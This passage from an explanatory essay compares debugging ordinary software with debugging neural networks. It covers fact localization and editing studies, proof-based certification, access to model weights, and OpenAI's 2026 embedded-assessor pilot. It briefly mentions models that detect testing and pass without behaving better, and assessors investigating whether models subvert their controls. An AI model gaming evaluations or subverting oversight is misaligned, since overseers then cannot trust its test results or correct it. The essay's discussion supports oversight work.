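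But ordinary software lacks complete specifications too. Even the specification for `adder2` is incomplete. If the input is 2,147,483,647, the largest number that an `int` usually holds, the sum doesn't fit, and the C language does not define what should happen. Software testers often work without knowing the right answer. A tester of a route planner may not know the shortest route between two towns, but can check that closing a road never makes it shorter. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The recruiter's test with 200 résumés already uses a rule of this kind, which is that the decision should not change if removing a gap leaves the applicant's total experience the same.

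Employment law supplies other rules. US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If the résumé model recommends interviews for 24% of men and 18% of women, the ratio is 0.75, and the company has a disparity to explain even if nobody has looked inside the model.

The missing specification therefore weakens the comparison less than it seems to, because people can write a standard one rule at a time and a computer can check each rule on thousands of résumés. The rules will still cover only the faults somebody has thought of, and employers and applicants may not agree on the rules.

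### Faults spread over many parts

The hospital's programmer could fix the report by changing the one line that misread the dates. In a network, several parts may do the same job, or later parts may compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one, so changing one part at a time can miss the cause.

An engineer could instead switch off combinations of parts, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 1,000 candidate neurons, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A count of 1,000 is optimistic, since the largest Gemma 3 model needed 286,000 neurons for a single token.

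Some faults do seem to have one location. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has collected questions that language models reliably answer strangely. In one, a person has had four drinks and everyone else has had eight, and models say the person should drive home. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's co-founder Dan Balsam, reports that a Goodfire researcher traced this answer to a single neuron. The neuron's activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Strengthening the neuron corrected the answer, apparently without side effects. Goodfire has also made a language model forget German but keep Dutch, a closely related language, by combining targeted training with a method that splits a network's weights into parts.

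The drinks neuron is as local a fault as the misread date. But it is only one example, and a company that sells debugging tools has more reason to talk about its successes than its failures. Balsam himself calls steering "cheating" as a solution. Steering shows that the neuron affects the answer, but the network still doesn't activate the neuron strongly enough by itself. He compares a network to an old codebase in which some modules communicate when they shouldn't and others don't when they should. In his view, researchers have become good at reading this code but have not solved refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

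Software has scattered faults as well. A program can be slow because a hundred functions each waste a little time, and no breakpoint will reveal the cause. The comparison therefore holds for only some faults in a network. An engineer can't tell beforehand which ones, so it is unsafe to stop at the first neuron that changes the score.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Finding where a network stores something may not help researchers change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, had learned.

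They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate a fact. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". When the researchers added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLPs at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back. The layers that restored the most probability would seem to hold the fact.

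To edit a fact, they used ROME, a method that changes one grid of weights in one MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability each edit achieved:

rewrite score = (after − before) / (1 − before)

An edit that raises the false answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores about 0.99.

Edits at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, worked slightly worse for the facts that tracing found there, with a correlation of −0.13. They should have worked best for those facts if the layer that stores a fact were the best place to change it. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across the nine layers tested, the choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

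The average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly how badly edits to the last layer went, and tracing had few other failures to predict. But the high scores also make tracing less useful as a guide, because they mean that edits worked almost everywhere, including in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. Hase and colleagues found much the same with other models, datasets, editing methods and measures of success. They also tried four other editing tasks, and tracing was most informative when the task closely resembled tracing itself, with a noisy subject and the correct answer as the goal. Even then, an engineer would have got better results by ignoring tracing and always editing an early or middle layer.

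The hospital's programmer could correct the average on the eye clinic's report by overwriting it with the right number just before the program prints it. The report would look right, but the program would still misread every date. An edit to a network may similarly override a fact at a later step instead of replacing it, so a successful edit doesn't confirm that the researchers found the mechanism.

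Later work suggests that the way researchers locate a fact in a model affects how well they can edit it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared edits to the parts of a model that look up a fact with edits to parts chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Edits to the lookup parts held up better when the question took another form, and the old fact was harder to restore through further training. This is good evidence that understanding a mechanism can help researchers repair a model, though the facts tested were simple, such as which sport an athlete plays.

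Edits also tend to be too narrow. If an engineer changes a model's answer about who someone's mother is, its answer about that person's siblings should often change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran et al., 2023) found that editing methods frequently failed to make such connected changes, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. In a conventional program, correcting the line that reads dates also corrects the later calculations that use those dates.

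### Checking a repair

Programmers check a repair by rerunning the case that failed and then cases that used to work, called regression tests. Engineers can do this with a network too. Hase and colleagues checked whether an edit to a fact about Paris, for example, still worked when they reworded the question, and whether it left similar facts about Marseille unchanged. The résumé model's engineers could rerun the recruiter's 200 résumés along with thousands of ordinary ones.

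However, each test is less reassuring for a network than for a program. A programmer can look up which functions use the line they changed, but changing one weight in a network can affect answers on apparently unrelated subjects. Goodfire's repair through training rewards, for instance, caused its models to lose some general ability. A model that can detect when it is being tested may also pass without behaving any better elsewhere.

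Neel Somani, who develops methods for proving what parts of a network do, proposes a much stricter standard. He argues that interpretability should aim to make models debuggable, meaning that an engineer can trace a failure to a mechanism, change that mechanism with predictable effects, and certify the result on a bounded domain (an exactly defined set of inputs).

To localise a failure in Somani's sense, the engineer has to look for counterexamples. For the résumé model, a counterexample would be a résumé that loses points for a gap while the supposed mechanism is inactive, or one that loses no points while it is active. This handles redundancy better than looking for a single cause, because a second route to the same rejection would turn up as a counterexample. The intervention must then remove the failure throughout the domain without damaging anything else in it. To certify the result,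 the engineer needs a proof that covers every input in the domain, including untested ones.

Somani compares neural networks to a web browser. Engineers can prove that a particular routine in Chrome handles memory safely, even though nobody can prove that Chrome will never crash. Similarly, he doesn't expect anyone to prove that a model will never produce harmful output, or to translate a whole transformer into readable code.

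A computer can test every possible input if there are few enough of them. Suppose the company builds test résumés from a template with 12 occupations, 30 levels of experience, 24 lengths of gap and 10 reasons for the gap. The model could score all 86,400 résumés in a day at one per second, and the company would then know how it treats each one without examining its activations. But if each résumé also includes a 50-token paragraph in the applicant's own words, there are about 10^260 possible paragraphs, which is too many to test.

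A proof can cover that many inputs because it deals with ranges of values. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2*g* − 6), where *g* is the length of the gap in years, and the domain contains gaps of up to two years. The largest possible value in the brackets is 2 × 2 − 6 = −2, so ReLU gives zero and the neuron is inactive for every gap in the domain.

Proofs become difficult when many neurons interact. If one neuron adds *x* to the score and another subtracts *x*, they always cancel out. But if *x* can be anything from 0 to 2, a method that tracks only each neuron's range will give a range of −2 to 2 for their total. Over many layers, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything useful. More exact methods treat each neuron's active and inactive states as separate cases, and the number of combinations can double with every neuron.

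The published certificates are for small networks. In 2017, a program called Reluplex proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers whose only task was to pick the largest of a few numbers. The better they understood a network, the shorter they could make the proof, but small errors that followed no pattern added up and weakened the guarantees. Somani's project turns isolated parts of a network into short programs and proves that each program matches its part on a bounded set of inputs. He considers standard attention the main obstacle to proofs about whole transformers, and suggests that developers could design models with a form of attention that is easier to verify.

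Nobody seems to have certified a repair to a full-sized chatbot in this way, but hardly any ordinary software meets Somani's standard either. The hospital's programmer would rerun the report, try a few other dates and stop there. Good regression tests may be enough for debugging, but an auditor has much more need of a proof.

### Getting access to the model

People who run a program on their own computer can usually attach a debugger to it, whether or not its publisher approves. Publishers can also release names from a program without releasing its source code. Microsoft does this for Windows with a symbol server, which stores files of debugging information separately from the programs. Each program contains an identifying number, which the debugger uses to request the file for that version. Microsoft's public files include function names but not local variable names, so an outside engineer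 can follow a stack trace through Windows without learning everything Microsoft's engineers know.

The developer of a closed model could publish a dictionary of labelled features, but the labels would be of little use to people who can't get the activations. Developers of the leading models keep the weights on their own servers. Some conventional software is closed too. For example, nobody outside Google can attach a debugger to its search engine. Developers withhold weights for commercial and security reasons, so access is the one missing condition that they could supply by deciding to.

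Open-weight models come closest to a program on one's own computer. Anyone can download Kimi K3, record its activations and change them. But its 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, so running it requires a server with many graphics processors. Researchers without one can send their experiments as Python code to the National Deep Inference Fabric, the shared service mentioned earlier. Anthropic's free tools for attribution graphs are also for open models, so neither they nor the shared service can help researchers study Claude or ChatGPT.

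Goodfire's Silico reduces the need for expertise. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, the user gives it a research goal, and its agent plans experiments, runs them across many computers, monitors their progress and returns results that the user can inspect. Its methods include probes, sparse autoencoders, causal analysis and tracing behaviour to training data. It costs $1,000 a month, which includes enough credit for five to ten experiments a week, or roughly $23 to $46 per experiment. The Cognitive Revolution compares this pricing with Goodfire's research contracts, which can easily reach seven figures, and adds that Goodfire plans special prices and grants for safety researchers.

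Most of Silico's known users are specialists. The companies Baseten and Prime Intellect use it to make models more efficient and to automate the later stages of training. The researcher Cameron Berg has used it to study whether models notice when someone inserts a concept into their activations. Goodfire markets it to teams that train or fine-tune models. A recruiter could ask it about career gaps in plain English, but only with access to the résumé model's weights. The recruiter would also have to notice when the agent had designed an experiment badly. Balsam wants users to feel like a lead researcher with a hundred graduate students, but most recruiters wouldn't have the research experience to tell when a student's result is too good to be true.

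### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Developers of closed models have recently begun to let outside assessors in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors.

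Under the terms described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff get considerably less access than an OpenAI employee has. The staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited written reasoning, a large number of old transcripts and some of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI covers the cost of computing but does not pay Transluce for the work. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report. Transluce can tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

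Apollo has more people and more time. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions for publication. OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give software companies the same opportunity, so this is probably the least worrying of the restrictions.

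In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Both points are fair, but reading the messages would help more with judging the company than with finding out why a model gave an answer.

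Assessors need the model's internals for that, and Goodfire is the one whose assignment centres on them. It will help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI had recently considered buying Goodfire. Mowshowitz adds that Goodfire reportedly declined, and he thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work. So although this arrangement comes closest to attaching a debugger to a leading closed model, it also looks the least like an independent audit.

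| Route | What people can examine | Who can use it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Everything in the downloaded model | People with the hardware and skills |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Activations of the open models it runs | Researchers who write Python |
| Silico | Models whose weights the user has | Mainly teams that train or fine-tune models |
| OpenAI's assessments | Selected models and records | Approved staff of four organisations |

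None of these routes lets a recruiter or a rejected applicant directly control a debugging tool for the model that made the decision. Open weights come closest, because any programmer can build a simple web page on top of an open model for other people to use. If the company that scored the résumés rents a closed model, the applicants can only wait for an assessor's report, and none of the four organisations has announced plans to look at hiring.
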